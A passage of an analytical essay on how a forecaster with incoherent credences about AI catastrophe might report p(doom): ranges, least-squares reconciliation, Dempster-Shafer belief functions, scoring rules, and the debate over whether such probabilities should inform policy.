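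Its weakness is that it treats every distinct judgment equally. If the forecaster once said 0.9 in a heated conversation and the analyst included that remark, the forecaster's range would extend to 0.9, however many of her considered judgments were lower. To exclude the remark, she would need a reason to treat it differently from the others, such as having said it without thinking. She has to decide for herself which of her statements were judgments, because no construction can settle that, and her decision can change the range as much as any choice of method.

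## The case for reporting a single number anyway

A forecaster whose credences conflict can treat them as imperfect measurements of one opinion and report her best estimate of that opinion. Surveyors do much the same when their measured distances and angles conflict. They assume every reading contains a small error and look for the position that best fits all the readings.

People who have to act on an estimate often need a single number. *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)* (Brown and Lindley, 1978) describes an American defence official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were under arms in Eastern Europe. The official could update a thorough study from the year before, or scale up a reliable figure for one part of Poland. The two calculations gave quite different answers, which supported different defence decisions, and the official could not have chosen between those decisions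 from a list of the answers.

### Stated credences as noisy measurements

In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978), Lindley, Tversky and Brown apply the surveyor's method to a person with conflicting credences. They suppose the person has coherent "true" credences but makes errors when putting them into numbers. A coherent observer then tries to recover the true credences from the stated ones. The observer can be someone else, or the same person in a more reflective mood.

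One of their examples has the same form as the AI forecaster's. A meteorologist gives a credence of 0.4 to rain on the first day, 0.8 to rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 to rain on both, although the first two numbers imply 0.32. The observer goes through four steps:

1. Set a prior, which is a probability distribution over the coherent credences that the meteorologist might really hold.
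2. Decide how large the meteorologist's errors tend to be. This determines how probable the three stated numbers would be for any given true credences.
3. Combine the two by Bayes' theorem into a posterior, a new distribution over the true credences in light of the stated numbers.
4. Report the mean of the posterior. Its spread shows how precisely the stated numbers locate the true ones.

Nau points out that when credences have to multiply together, as they do here, the mean can itself be incoherent, so the observer must report the most probable set of credences instead.

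The calculation becomes much easier if the prior is nearly flat and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The answer is then approximately the least-squares solution, which is the coherent set of credences with the smallest sum of squared differences from the stated ones.

The result is an estimate of what the person believes, which may be far from the truth. Lindley and colleagues have a separate method for an observer who wants a probability for the event itself. In their example, someone gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its not happening. Reconciling the two numbers gives 0.65. An observer who started at 0.5 and thinks this person is a good judge moves to 0.77, because a good judge would be more likely to state those numbers if the event were going to happen. Using this method for AI catastrophe would require knowing what forecasters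 tend to say when a catastrophe is coming and when it is not, and forecasters have no such track record.

The same report contains a larger example, in which one of the three authors made seven probability judgments about how another would die. The judgments conflict in two ways. The four causes of death cover every possibility, but their probabilities add up to only 0.95. The judgments conditional on a natural death make heart failure 1.32 times as likely as cancer, while the unconditional ones make it 1.22 times as likely. These ratios should match because heart failure and cancer are both natural causes.

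Lindley and colleagues leave this example unsolved. Nau solves it by making the largest violation of any judgment as small as possible, with all weights equal. Least squares with equal error sizes gives nearly the same answer:

| Judgment | Stated | Nau | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.33 | 0.343 | 0.350 |
| Cancer | 0.27 | 0.282 | 0.275 |
| Any other disease | 0.23 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
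| Unnatural causes | 0.12 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Heart failure, if the death is natural | 0.41 | 0.395 | 0.403 |
| Cancer, if the death is natural | 0.31 | 0.325 | 0.317 |
| Any other disease, if the death is natural | 0.28 | 0.280 | 0.280 |

The two methods never differ by more than 0.01. With a conflict this small, a single set of numbers loses very little information, and most readers would find it more useful than a set of repairs.

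### The forecaster's single number

The forecaster's three judgments (0.8, 0.5 and 0.1) conflict much more. If they all have the same error size, least squares puts her p(doom) for 2100 at 0.27.

A shortcut from Lindley and colleagues shows where this comes from. She has in effect estimated the probability of catastrophe twice, once directly, as 0.1, and once by multiplying 0.8 by 0.5, which gives 0.4. Multiplying by 0.5 halves an error in the 0.8, and multiplying by 0.8 shrinks an error in the 0.5 to 80% of its size, so the variance of the product is about 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89 times that of the direct estimate. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives 0.26, close to the exact answer.

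The result also depends on the scale on which the errors are equal. Lindley and colleagues often prefer log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because they expect people to make smaller absolute errors with probabilities near 0 or 1 than with those near one half. The step from 0.1 to 0.2 is twice as long on this scale as the step from 0.5 to 0.6, so raising the forecaster's direct estimate of 0.1 counts as a larger change, and her resulting p(doom) falls to 0.22.

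She could also skip the model of errors and take a simple average. The average of the three repairs is 0.20, which would suit an observer who thinks exactly one of her numbers is wrong and, having seen all three, considers each equally likely to be the wrong one. Averaging the direct and implied estimates gives 0.25, which suits someone who trusts both equally.

| Method | Advanced AI by 2100 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Catastrophe by 2100 |
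|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, probabilities | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Least squares, log-odds | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three repairs | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Average of the two estimates | not given | not given | 0.25 |

Lindley and colleagues found their method fairly robust to the choice of scale. In one of their examples, the direct estimate of the probability of an energy crisis is 0.7 and the implied estimate is 0.65, and reconciling them gives 0.67 on both scales. But those estimates differ by only 0.05, whereas the forecaster's differ by 0.3.

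But least squares depends less on how she divides her reasoning than the average of the repairs does. If she splits her conditional estimate into the same two steps as before, the least-squares answer on the probability scale moves only from 0.27 to 0.28.

### Whether equal weights express ignorance

All four results depend on treating something equally. A defender can say that ignorance requires this, because the forecaster has no reason to trust one of her judgments more than another and unequal weights would imply knowledge she lacks. Nau uses equal weights in the cause-of-death example "for lack of further information", and they seem harmless there.

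However, she can treat her judgments equally in several ways, and her ignorance gives her no basis for choosing among them. Errors of equal size in probability differ in size in log-odds, just as equal ranges of side length in the cube factory correspond to unequal ranges of area. She can also give equal weight to her judgments, to her repairs or to her two estimates of catastrophe.

The best reply is that the choice of method matters less than it seems to. The four methods all put her p(doom) between 0.20 and 0.27, a much narrower spread than 0.1 to 0.4. If several natural ways of being even-handed agree on roughly a quarter, reporting that number is far less arbitrary than picking 0.1 or 0.4. The argument from arbitrariness was unfair to this option because it compared the range with the choice of one repair.

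But the agreement depends on her judgments being equally reliable, and having no opinion about their reliability is different from thinking they are equally reliable. Kaplan's distinction between being undecided and being indifferent applies here too. If the typical error in her direct estimate is twice that in the other two, least squares on the probability scale gives 0.35. If it is half that in the other two, the answer is 0.18. Someone who has no idea how large her errors are cannot rule out either case, so giving the three judgments equal weight is a further judgment that she has not supported.

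The forecaster may be able to show that some of her conflicting estimates are more reliable than others. Lindley and colleagues asked a person to give a range for each of several estimates about his own death, and treated a wider range as a sign of larger errors. If the forecaster could do this with confidence, a single number would be easier to defend, though it would still depend on ranges she had to supply herself.

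Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that their method is demanding. They say it is reasonable, and perhaps necessary, to require information about the sizes of errors and whether errors tend to occur together when reconciling judgments in practice. They also admit that the observer's own judgments could be incoherent. Correcting those would require a second observer, and so on without end, unless one assumes coherence at some stage.

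Lindley and colleagues even describe a rival approach that resembles reporting every repair: start with all the coherent values and add conditions that rule some out. If someone gives 0.62 to an event and 0.34 to its not happening, for instance, the reconciled probability of the event should presumably lie between 0.62 and 0.66. They call this a viable alternative, but doubt that anyone could find compelling conditions that lead to a single answer. The forecaster has the same problem, because the condition that no other function should fit her judgments better leaves her with everything from 0.1 to 0.4, and she needs error sizes to narrow that range.

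### Why ranges are hard to score

Critics of ranges also argue from accuracy. (Adam Elga's argument about betting concerns decisions instead.) A scoring rule grades a forecast after the outcome. The best-known one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Low scores are better. If someone has a credence of p and reports r, her expected score is

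(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

She cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when she reports r = p. A rule is strictly proper if, as here, every forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting her true credence. Strictly proper rules reward people for being both honest and well informed.

Extending this to ranges is difficult. If we score a range by the best number in it, everyone should report 0 to 1, which always gets a perfect score. If we score it by the worst number in it, nobody should report a range, because any single number inside the range does at least as well whatever happens.

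A compromise creates a different problem. If the score weights the best number in a reported range at 70% and the worst at 30%, someone whose credence is exactly 0.25 expects to score best by reporting a range of 0.125 to 0.4375. A reader could not tell whether that person had an unsettled opinion or had a settled one and widened the report to improve their expected score.

In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that this problem is general by proving that no continuous rule that gives a single number as its score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. James Joyce holds that credences are rational because of their accuracy and that sets of probability functions should represent them. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that Joyce has to give up one of these views.

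Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues more directly that a concern for accuracy can never require a range. Imagine a coin whose chance of landing heads you know only to be between 0.05 and 0.95. Many defenders of ranges say that your credence in heads should be that whole range. Schoenfield replies as follows, measuring accuracy from 0 to 1 with 1 as the best:

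1. If the coin lands heads, your range has some accuracy, say 0.7.
2. As an exact credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads moves without jumps from 0 to 1. Some exact credence must therefore also have an accuracy of 0.7 in that case.
3. If the range and this exact credence differed in accuracy when the coin landed tails, one of them would be better in that case and no worse in the other.
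4. No coherent opinion, whether exact or a range, can be beaten in this way by another.
5. So the two are equally accurate however the coin lands.

Step 4 is the most open to question. Schoenfield defends it by noting that, on the view under attack, for each such opinion, some possible evidence would require it. Defenders of that view can hardly accept a measure of accuracy on which a required opinion is needlessly inaccurate.

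If the argument works, it also applies to the forecaster's credences in catastrophe and no catastrophe. For any acceptable numerical measure of accuracy, some exact credence is as accurate as her range whether or not a catastrophe occurs. But that credence can differ from one measure to another, so she cannot use the argument to decide which number to report. And because the exact credence and the range are equally accurate, accuracy gives her no reason to replace one with the other.

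Someone might say that the accuracy of a range of credences should not be a single number. Schoenfield's second argument addresses this case and shows that a credence of 0.5 is never less accurate than a range centred on 0.5. The argument depends on symmetry between heads and tails, so it does not cover a range from 0.1 to 0.4.

The tie is awkward when you know that a coin is fair. A range centred on 0.5 would be no less accurate than 0.5 itself, so accuracy could not require you to have a credence of 0.5. Yet most philosophers think that you should match your credence to a known chance. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who accepts this, and who bases every rational requirement on accuracy, should deny that such ranges are permissible. Schoenfield does not conclude that everyone must have exact credences, because when the evidence is complicated, it may be indeterminate what someone's credence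 is or should be.

These results are about what someone should believe, or how to reward what she reports. The forecaster who gives 0.1 to 0.4 is instead reporting what her conflicting judgments commit her to. Her range can describe her opinion correctly without being a better forecast than 0.25. But readers usually ask for p(doom) because they want a forecast, so the accuracy argument gives some reason not to report only the range.

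### New ways to elicit a range

Recent work offers ways around the 2012 theorem. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) consider the person who will use the forecast and must turn the range into a decision, perhaps by averaging or by preparing for the worst case. If forecasters know nothing about the user's method, the impossibility returns because they cannot tell which report would serve them best, but if they know the exact method, they can tailor their report to it. Singh and colleagues propose that the user announce only the odds of using each method, with the score depending on which one the user draws. They show that reporting the true range can then be the forecaster's best strategy.

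As a rough illustration, suppose the user will draw either the top or the bottom of the forecaster's range and score that number with a strictly proper rule. If the forecaster applies the same method to her own credences, her best report has 0.4 as the top and 0.1 as the bottom. Singh and colleagues treat two sets as the same report if they have the same averages, so their method can't distinguish a set that contains only 0.1 and 0.4 from one that also includes the values between them.

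The three authors of the 2012 theorem have also returned to the problem. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary strictly proper rule for single numbers, but ask which of those numbers a person would be willing to submit. The answer depends on how she decides when her credences disagree:

- If she accepts a number only when it is the best choice according to some function in her set, she accepts 0.1 and 0.4 and nothing in between.
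- If she rejects a number only when some other number is better according to every function in her set, she accepts everything from 0.1 to 0.4.
- If she looks for the best worst case under the Brier score, she submits only 0.4, the number in her range closest to 0.5.

The first two answers are the same for every strictly proper rule. An ordinary scoring rule can therefore reveal a range, as long as someone finds out every number the forecaster would accept. She still submits only one number at a time, so the method does not show that a range is the better forecast.

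Scoring single numbers has limits too. According to *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a rule that is proper for people who care only about their expected payment need not be proper for people who dislike risk. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a strictly proper rule stops being proper when forecasters give extra weight to their score in one outcome, for instance because that outcome would settle the question sooner.

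The second problem is especially serious for existential catastrophe, because a forecaster may not expect to be around to enjoy a good score if the catastrophe happens. Suppose her credence in catastrophe is 0.25. If she gives her score in that outcome half the weight of her score in the other, her best report under the Brier score is 0.14. If she gives it no weight, her best report is 0. Payments based on the outcome therefore cannot reliably motivate forecasters to report a single p(doom) honestly. This does not undermine the argument that a single number is at least as accurate as a range, since that argument does not depend on anyone being paid.

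### One number and how easily it would move

A single number does not show how firmly someone holds it. Lindley and colleagues compare a coin with a thumbtack. Your credence that the coin will land heads is 0.5, and further thought is unlikely to change it. Your credence that the thumbtack will land on its head might also be 0.5, but thinking about the problem another way could easily give you a very different number.

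Gregory Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), suggests that people give their exact best guess even when they are very unsure of it, and add how resilient it is, meaning how far they would expect it to move with more thought or evidence. The forecaster might say that her p(doom) for 2100 is 0.25 but that a week of careful thought could easily move it by 0.15 in either direction. Brown and Lindley had proposed a similar way to reconcile judgments, which was to ask people how far each judgment might shift on reflection and then change the stable ones least. They admitted that they had not fully worked out why this should be right.

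The surveyor's method can give a rough figure for resilience if the forecaster first assumes errors large enough to make the conflict between her estimates unsurprising. She needs this step because the usual formula makes the reconciled number about twice as precise as the direct estimate, however badly the two estimates disagree. If each of her judgments has a typical error of 0.22, a gap of 0.3 between her estimates is about what she should expect. The approximate calculation then gives 0.26 with a standard error of 0.15, or a range of roughly 0.11 to 0.41.

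This is almost the same as the range from her repairs. They are similar partly because two estimates that are about equally reliable and differ by a typical amount will each lie roughly one standard error from their average. But the standard error implies that her true credence is more likely to be near 0.26 than near 0.4, while the range doesn't imply that any value inside it is more likely than another.

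Reporting a single credence along with its resilience gives readers a number they can use in a calculation and lets them judge whether it is worth asking the forecaster to think further. Suppose one forecaster has spent years on the conflict between her credences and expects never to resolve it, while another noticed hers this morning and expects to resolve it by Friday. Both might report 0.1 to 0.4, and only a statement of resilience would show the difference.

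A forecaster who expects to settle on one of several credences can also use that expectation to choose a single number. Coherent people who expect to learn something should have a credence equal to the average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each. If the forecaster expects to settle on either 0.1 or 0.4, reporting 0.25 means that she thinks she is equally likely to settle on either, and reporting 0.20 means that she sees a one-in-three chance of settling on 0.4. Levi denied that rival credences are true or false, but there is a fact about which one she will hold next month, and she can guess at it. It is less clear that the averaging rule applies when she expects to change her mind without learning anything new about the world.

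The range adds information about the conflict itself. A coherent forecaster might also report 0.25 and say that a week's thought could move it by 0.15, because she has read little about AI. Her readers could help by sending her better evidence. The forecaster in the running example instead needs to work out why her direct estimate disagrees with the others, and her three repairs show her where to look. Brown and Lindley warn that analysts who collect only enough judgments to produce one answer will never notice an inconsistency. A forecaster who reports one number and its resilience can likewise leave her readers unaware of a conflict, even if she knows about it.

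## The case for replacing or withholding the probability

The single number and the range both express the forecaster's opinion in probabilities. Some researchers think probabilities describe the risk of AI catastrophe poorly, either because they hide how little anyone knows or because nobody can justify them. One proposal is to report the strength of the evidence on each side instead. Another is that governments should not base policy on p(doom) at all, which would rule out ranges as well as single numbers.

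### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star, meaning the degree to which the evidence supports it, is 1/6. At most four sides can have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

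Belief and Plausibility come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn uses it to describe an opinion about catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1:

- C, the certainty that catastrophe will happen
- N, the certainty that it will not
- I, ignorance

The triplet [C, N, I] for the star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides C by C + N.

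With ordinary probabilities, anyone who gives 0.3 to an event must give 0.7 to the event not happening. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, question whether an engineer who gives 0.3 to a component causing a system failure really gives 0.7 to the component not causing it. The engineer may have some evidence of a fault and none that the component is sound. The triplet [0.3, 0, 0.7] can express this, with 0.3 assigned to a fault, 0 to no fault, and 0.7 left uncommitted between the two.

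A single probability can also hide very different opinions. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25, but catastrophe is fairly implausible under the first, while under the second it has a Plausibility of 0.997 and almost no support. The second triplet gives 0.25 only if its ignorance, the third number, is left out. Splitting that ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give a probability of almost 0.5.

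Despite the brief's title, Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

These questions might remove the forecaster's conflict. Lohn suspects that some experts say "probability" when they mean Belief. Suppose the forecaster's direct estimate of 0.1 was her view of how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, while the 0.4 implied by her other judgments was a probability. The triplet [0.1, 0.15, 0.75] fits both, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.15) = 0.4. She would then have answered two different questions, and neither number would need to change. If she meant a probability both times, the conflict remains.

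### When Belief and Plausibility are not bounds

A forecaster with the triplet [0.1, 0.6, 0.3] has a Belief of 0.1 and a Plausibility of 0.4. She could instead report a p(doom) of 0.1 to 0.4, because each way of dividing her ignorance between the two outcomes gives a probability in that range. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* states that every Belief function is the lower probability of some set of probability functions, and its Plausibility is the upper probability. A range can therefore express everything that a single triplet does.

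The two approaches can give different results when someone learns something new. In an example from *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2015), the suspects in a crime are a father, a mother and their son. Evidence of weight 0.9 points to the parents without favouring either, and evidence of weight 0.1 points to the son. Then you learn that the culprit is male. Kerkvliet and Meester transfer all the evidence against the parents to the father, whose guilt now has a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.9.

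With a set of probability functions, the probability that the father is guilty can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, depending on how each function divides the 0.9 between the parents. The range is the same after you learn that the culprit is male, so the Belief of 0.9 is its upper bound, not its lower bound. Kerkvliet and Meester find 0.9 the more appropriate answer, but that answer requires assuming that evidence against the couple counts fully against whichever of them remains a suspect.

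Combining conflicting sources can also break the link, as Lohn points out. The brief's main example has two experts who give catastrophe 0.15 and 0.20 and are certain of the rest, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The calculation starts by multiplying their numbers:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

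Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility, the supposed lower and upper bounds, are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. That is far below what either expert said. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

### The forecaster as two sources

The same calculation can be applied to the forecaster's direct estimate of 0.1 and implied estimate of 0.4. The result depends on the rule used and on whether the remaining 0.9 and 0.6 represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen or ignorance. Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each source only 30% and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

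| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Experts at 0.15 and 0.20: Belief, Plausibility | Forecaster at 0.1 and 0.4: Belief, Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03, 0.32 | 0.04, 0.46 |
| Certainty against, 30% trust | Dempster | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.11, 0.62 |
| Certainty against, 30% trust | Yager | 0.076, 0.59 | 0.11, 0.64 |
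| Ignorance | Either | 0.32, 1 | 0.46, 1 |

In the first row, the forecaster's result of 0.07 is lower than both of her estimates. When no weight is assigned to ignorance, Dempster's rule treats 0.5 as neutral, so it counts 0.1 and 0.4 as two separate pieces of evidence against catastrophe. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for two people who started at 0.5 and then found independent evidence. If they had started at 0.01 instead, their evidence would have raised their estimates to 0.1 and 0.4, and together it would justify a probability of 0.88.

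Yager's rule gives a gap from 0.04 to 0.46, which contains her whole range. The rule also produces a gap when the sources agree, so this gap is not simply a cautious response to her conflict. Two experts who both say 0.1 get a Belief of 0.01 and a Plausibility of 0.19. If ten experts all say 0.1 and an analyst combines them in one step, Plausibility rises to 0.65.

Both rules assume independent sources, but the forecaster made both estimates from the same body of evidence. Independence is hard to check even when the sources are separate. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* notes that Dempster stressed how vague independence is in practice.

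Kerkvliet and Meester show that Dempster's rule combines two estimates as if they were for unrelated events known to have the same outcome. If catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 on one planet and 0.4 on another, unrelated planet, both suffer it with probability 0.04 and both escape with probability 0.54. Given that the planets met the same fate, the probability that it was catastrophe is 0.04/0.58, or about 0.07. But the forecaster has made two estimates for one planet, so Kerkvliet and Meester reject the rule, though they keep belief functions.

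*Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) covers a case close to the forecaster's. When two pieces of information constrain the same probability function, they are not distinct, so combining them by Dempster's rule is a mistake. The correct procedure is to keep only the functions that satisfy both constraints. The forecaster's original problem is that no function satisfies all her constraints, so this procedure leaves her with none.

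The mistake is clearer when the forecaster is coherent. If her direct and implied estimates were both 0.1, she would have nothing to repair, yet Dempster's rule would reduce her p(doom) to 0.012. Wang (2013) raises a more basic problem in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, arguing that the theory becomes inconsistent if it treats ordinary probabilities as a special case of Belief functions and also uses Dempster's rule to combine distinct bodies of evidence. Entering 0.1 and 0.4 as triplets without ignorance relies on both assumptions.

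Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling instead for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. With equal weights, this method multiplies the square roots of the two experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It gives the forecaster 0.21 and leaves two estimates of 0.1 at 0.1. It suits her best of the brief's methods, but it returns a single probability when the estimates include no ignorance, and like the other averages, it assumes equal weights without support.

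### What Lohn concedes

Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that the available rules give varied and sometimes strange results. The brief cites Lotfi Zadeh, who is known for an example of this kind. Suppose one analyst gives 0.99 to misuse as the cause of an AI catastrophe and 0.01 to war, while another gives 0.99 to an accident and 0.01 to war. Combining their estimates with Dempster's rule makes war certain, because it is the only cause to which both analysts gave any weight.

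No rule is always best, and Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. They may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice with, or more accurate if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what the expert says. Nobody can tell which, because there are no catastrophes to check against. Lohn's main reason for using them is that they communicate risk better.

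A triplet shows readers how much the forecaster thinks she doesn't know, which neither 0.25 nor the range 0.1 to 0.4 does. But once Yager's rule has converted the conflict between her judgments into ignorance, readers can no longer tell that the judgments conflict. She could answer the two extra questions alongside her range, and her answers would be useful without any of the combination rules.

### Why governments might ignore p(doom)

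The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that better ways of expressing such estimates would not make them fit for policy. They set out their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology:

1. A government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it acts on a probability, it must be able to justify that probability to the public.
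2. Insurers justify their estimates with records of similar cases. AI extinction has no similar cases. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
3. A reliable theory could replace past cases. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from many small impacts to rare large ones and use physics to estimate the damage. No comparable model exists for AI.
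4. Without past cases or a theory, forecasters are guessing, and the guesses of well-informed people differ by orders of magnitude.
5. A good track record cannot rescue the guesses, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI extinction, and scoring rules barely detect people who exaggerate very small risks.
6. Forecasters may also lean towards high estimates, since people who think AI could transform or destroy the world are more likely to study it.
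7. Governments should therefore not base policy on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor support step 5 with two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the true probability, but the second never reports less than 1%. The first would have a 95% chance of getting the better score only after about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

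This matters a great deal if the dispute is between 1% and one in a million, but much less for the forecaster. Suppose two people forecast a series of independent events, each with a true probability of 0.1. One always says 0.1 and the other always says 0.4. After about twenty events, the first has a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. The forecaster's difficulty is the other half of step 5, that success with those events might not carry over to AI catastrophe.

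Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and they accept that one can assign probabilities to unique events. In a footnote, they say that a forecaster's true belief tends to be a wide range rather than a single value. This is a reason to use a range to describe her belief, but a government has no better reason to act on the range than on a single value.

### What they have said since

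Their position has changed little. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they called cost-benefit analysis based on AI risk probabilities "unviable". They added that the effects of policies are just as uncertain, and that restricting access to AI might even raise the risk of catastrophe. They recommended resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, and measures that would help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections.

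That September, in a guide to the essay, they warned institutions against "the false comfort of prediction". *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argued that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than other policies, especially where resilience could be enough, and gave no probabilities. In 2026, they still listed the 2024 essay as foundational in *At a glance*, a list of their most important work.

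### Declining to estimate still leaves a choice

In the comments on AI as Normal Technology, one reader objected by asking how the essay could confidently conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. Another wrote that any choice between preparing for one future and preparing for another "will reflect a decision about likelihood". A government that turns down a costly safeguard acts as if it thought the risk too small to justify the cost, whether or not it states a probability.

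Narayanan and Kapoor can answer part of this. They argue against restrictions on the principle that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. A government could follow that principle without any view about the probability of catastrophe. It could also adopt measures that help in every future, because the probability makes little difference to whether those measures are worth having.

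But some of their proposals do not help in every future. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open releases of AI models, though they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. That is reasonable only if superintelligence is sufficiently unlikely, or would arrive slowly enough for governments to change course in time. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.4 would probably not accept the advice, so it still depends partly on a judgment about likelihood.

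The reader who wrote of "a decision about likelihood" also defended numbers as a way to communicate. One expert could use "extremely unlikely" to mean 2% and another could use it to mean 0.0001%, and a government might prepare for the first risk and ignore the second. Removing the numbers would hide this disagreement without settling it, though this does not show that either number is well founded.

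### Whether incoherence strengthens their case

Narayanan and Kapoor point to disagreement between forecasters. In the running example, a single forecaster's own estimates differ by a factor of four, so she cannot attribute the difference to someone else's evidence or worldview. She would probably also struggle to meet their demand for justification. If a government asked her to explain her direct estimate of 0.1, she would presumably describe how likely advanced AI is and how dangerous it would be. But her own figures for those lead to 0.4, so her explanation would undermine her direct estimate.

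Still, incoherence is weak evidence that a subject is beyond forecasting. The meteorologist in Lindley, Tversky and Brown's example gave incoherent probabilities for two days of rain, even though weather forecasters have many past cases to learn from. Coherence would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor either. If the forecaster raised her direct estimate to 0.4, her numbers would be coherent, but she would have no more past cases or theory than before.

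Governments can check a forecaster's p(doom) for coherence without a track record and before the outcome is known. They can ask for the judgments behind the number and see whether those judgments lead to the same figure. A number that passes could still be unreliable, but a failure would show governments which judgments to question.

Reporting the range does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because its ends come from the same judgments they regard as guesses. If the forecaster agrees that nothing supports any of her three judgments (0.8, 0.5 and 0.1), she should withdraw them all. Her p(doom) for 2100 would then range from 0 to 1, which Lohn would write as [0, 0, 1]. If she thinks the judgments reflect some real evidence, she can keep the range from 0.1 to 0.4, but she should also give policymakers her reasons for all three.

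## How wide the range becomes for AI catastrophe

How useful it is to report a range depends partly on how badly a person's own judgments about AI conflict. A single set of numbers lost very little in the cause-of-death example, but it would hide the fourfold gap between the forecaster's two estimates. Most people who think about AI risk have little use for a range if their judgments conflict as little as those in the cause-of-death example. Reporting a range is also hardly better than declining to answer if it usually runs from near 0 to near 1.

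### What would measure the width

Measuring one person's range requires asking them several linked questions about the same outcome and period. The forecaster's three answers are the smallest useful set. They also have to answer each question without adjusting their answer to fit the others, since people who notice a conflict may remove it before anyone records it.

Disagreement between people doesn't show how much any one person's judgments conflict. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The figures differ by a factor of 250, yet every member of both groups could have been coherent. Conversely, people who all say 0.1 could all hold other judgments that imply 0.4.

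Two answers from one person conflict only if they concern the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares sceptical and concerned forecasters who differed by roughly 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics put it at about 0.1%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included extinction, major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics' two answers are compatible because the second question covers far more outcomes and a much longer period.

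### How a chain of judgments produces width

Many estimates of p(doom) come from multiplying conditional probabilities. Suppose catastrophe requires six steps, and someone gives each a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have happened. The product is 0.26. Lowering one step to 0.7 reduces the product only to 0.23, but lowering all six to 0.7 reduces it to 0.12, and raising all six to 0.9 increases it to 0.53.

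Those extremes require six errors in the same direction. If each step could independently lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the product would fall between about 0.22 and 0.31 roughly two-thirds of the time. But one person's errors are probably not independent. Someone too gloomy about human institutions will tend to overestimate every step that depends on them.

These widths are illustrative, and they describe doubt about each step rather than conflict between judgments. Someone who assigns exactly 0.8 to each step, and thinks catastrophe can happen only through these steps, has a single p(doom) of 0.26. If she also gives a direct estimate of 0.1, her judgments conflict and her coherent alternatives run from 0.1 to 0.26. To keep the 0.1 by changing only one step, she would have to lower that step from 0.8 to about 0.31.

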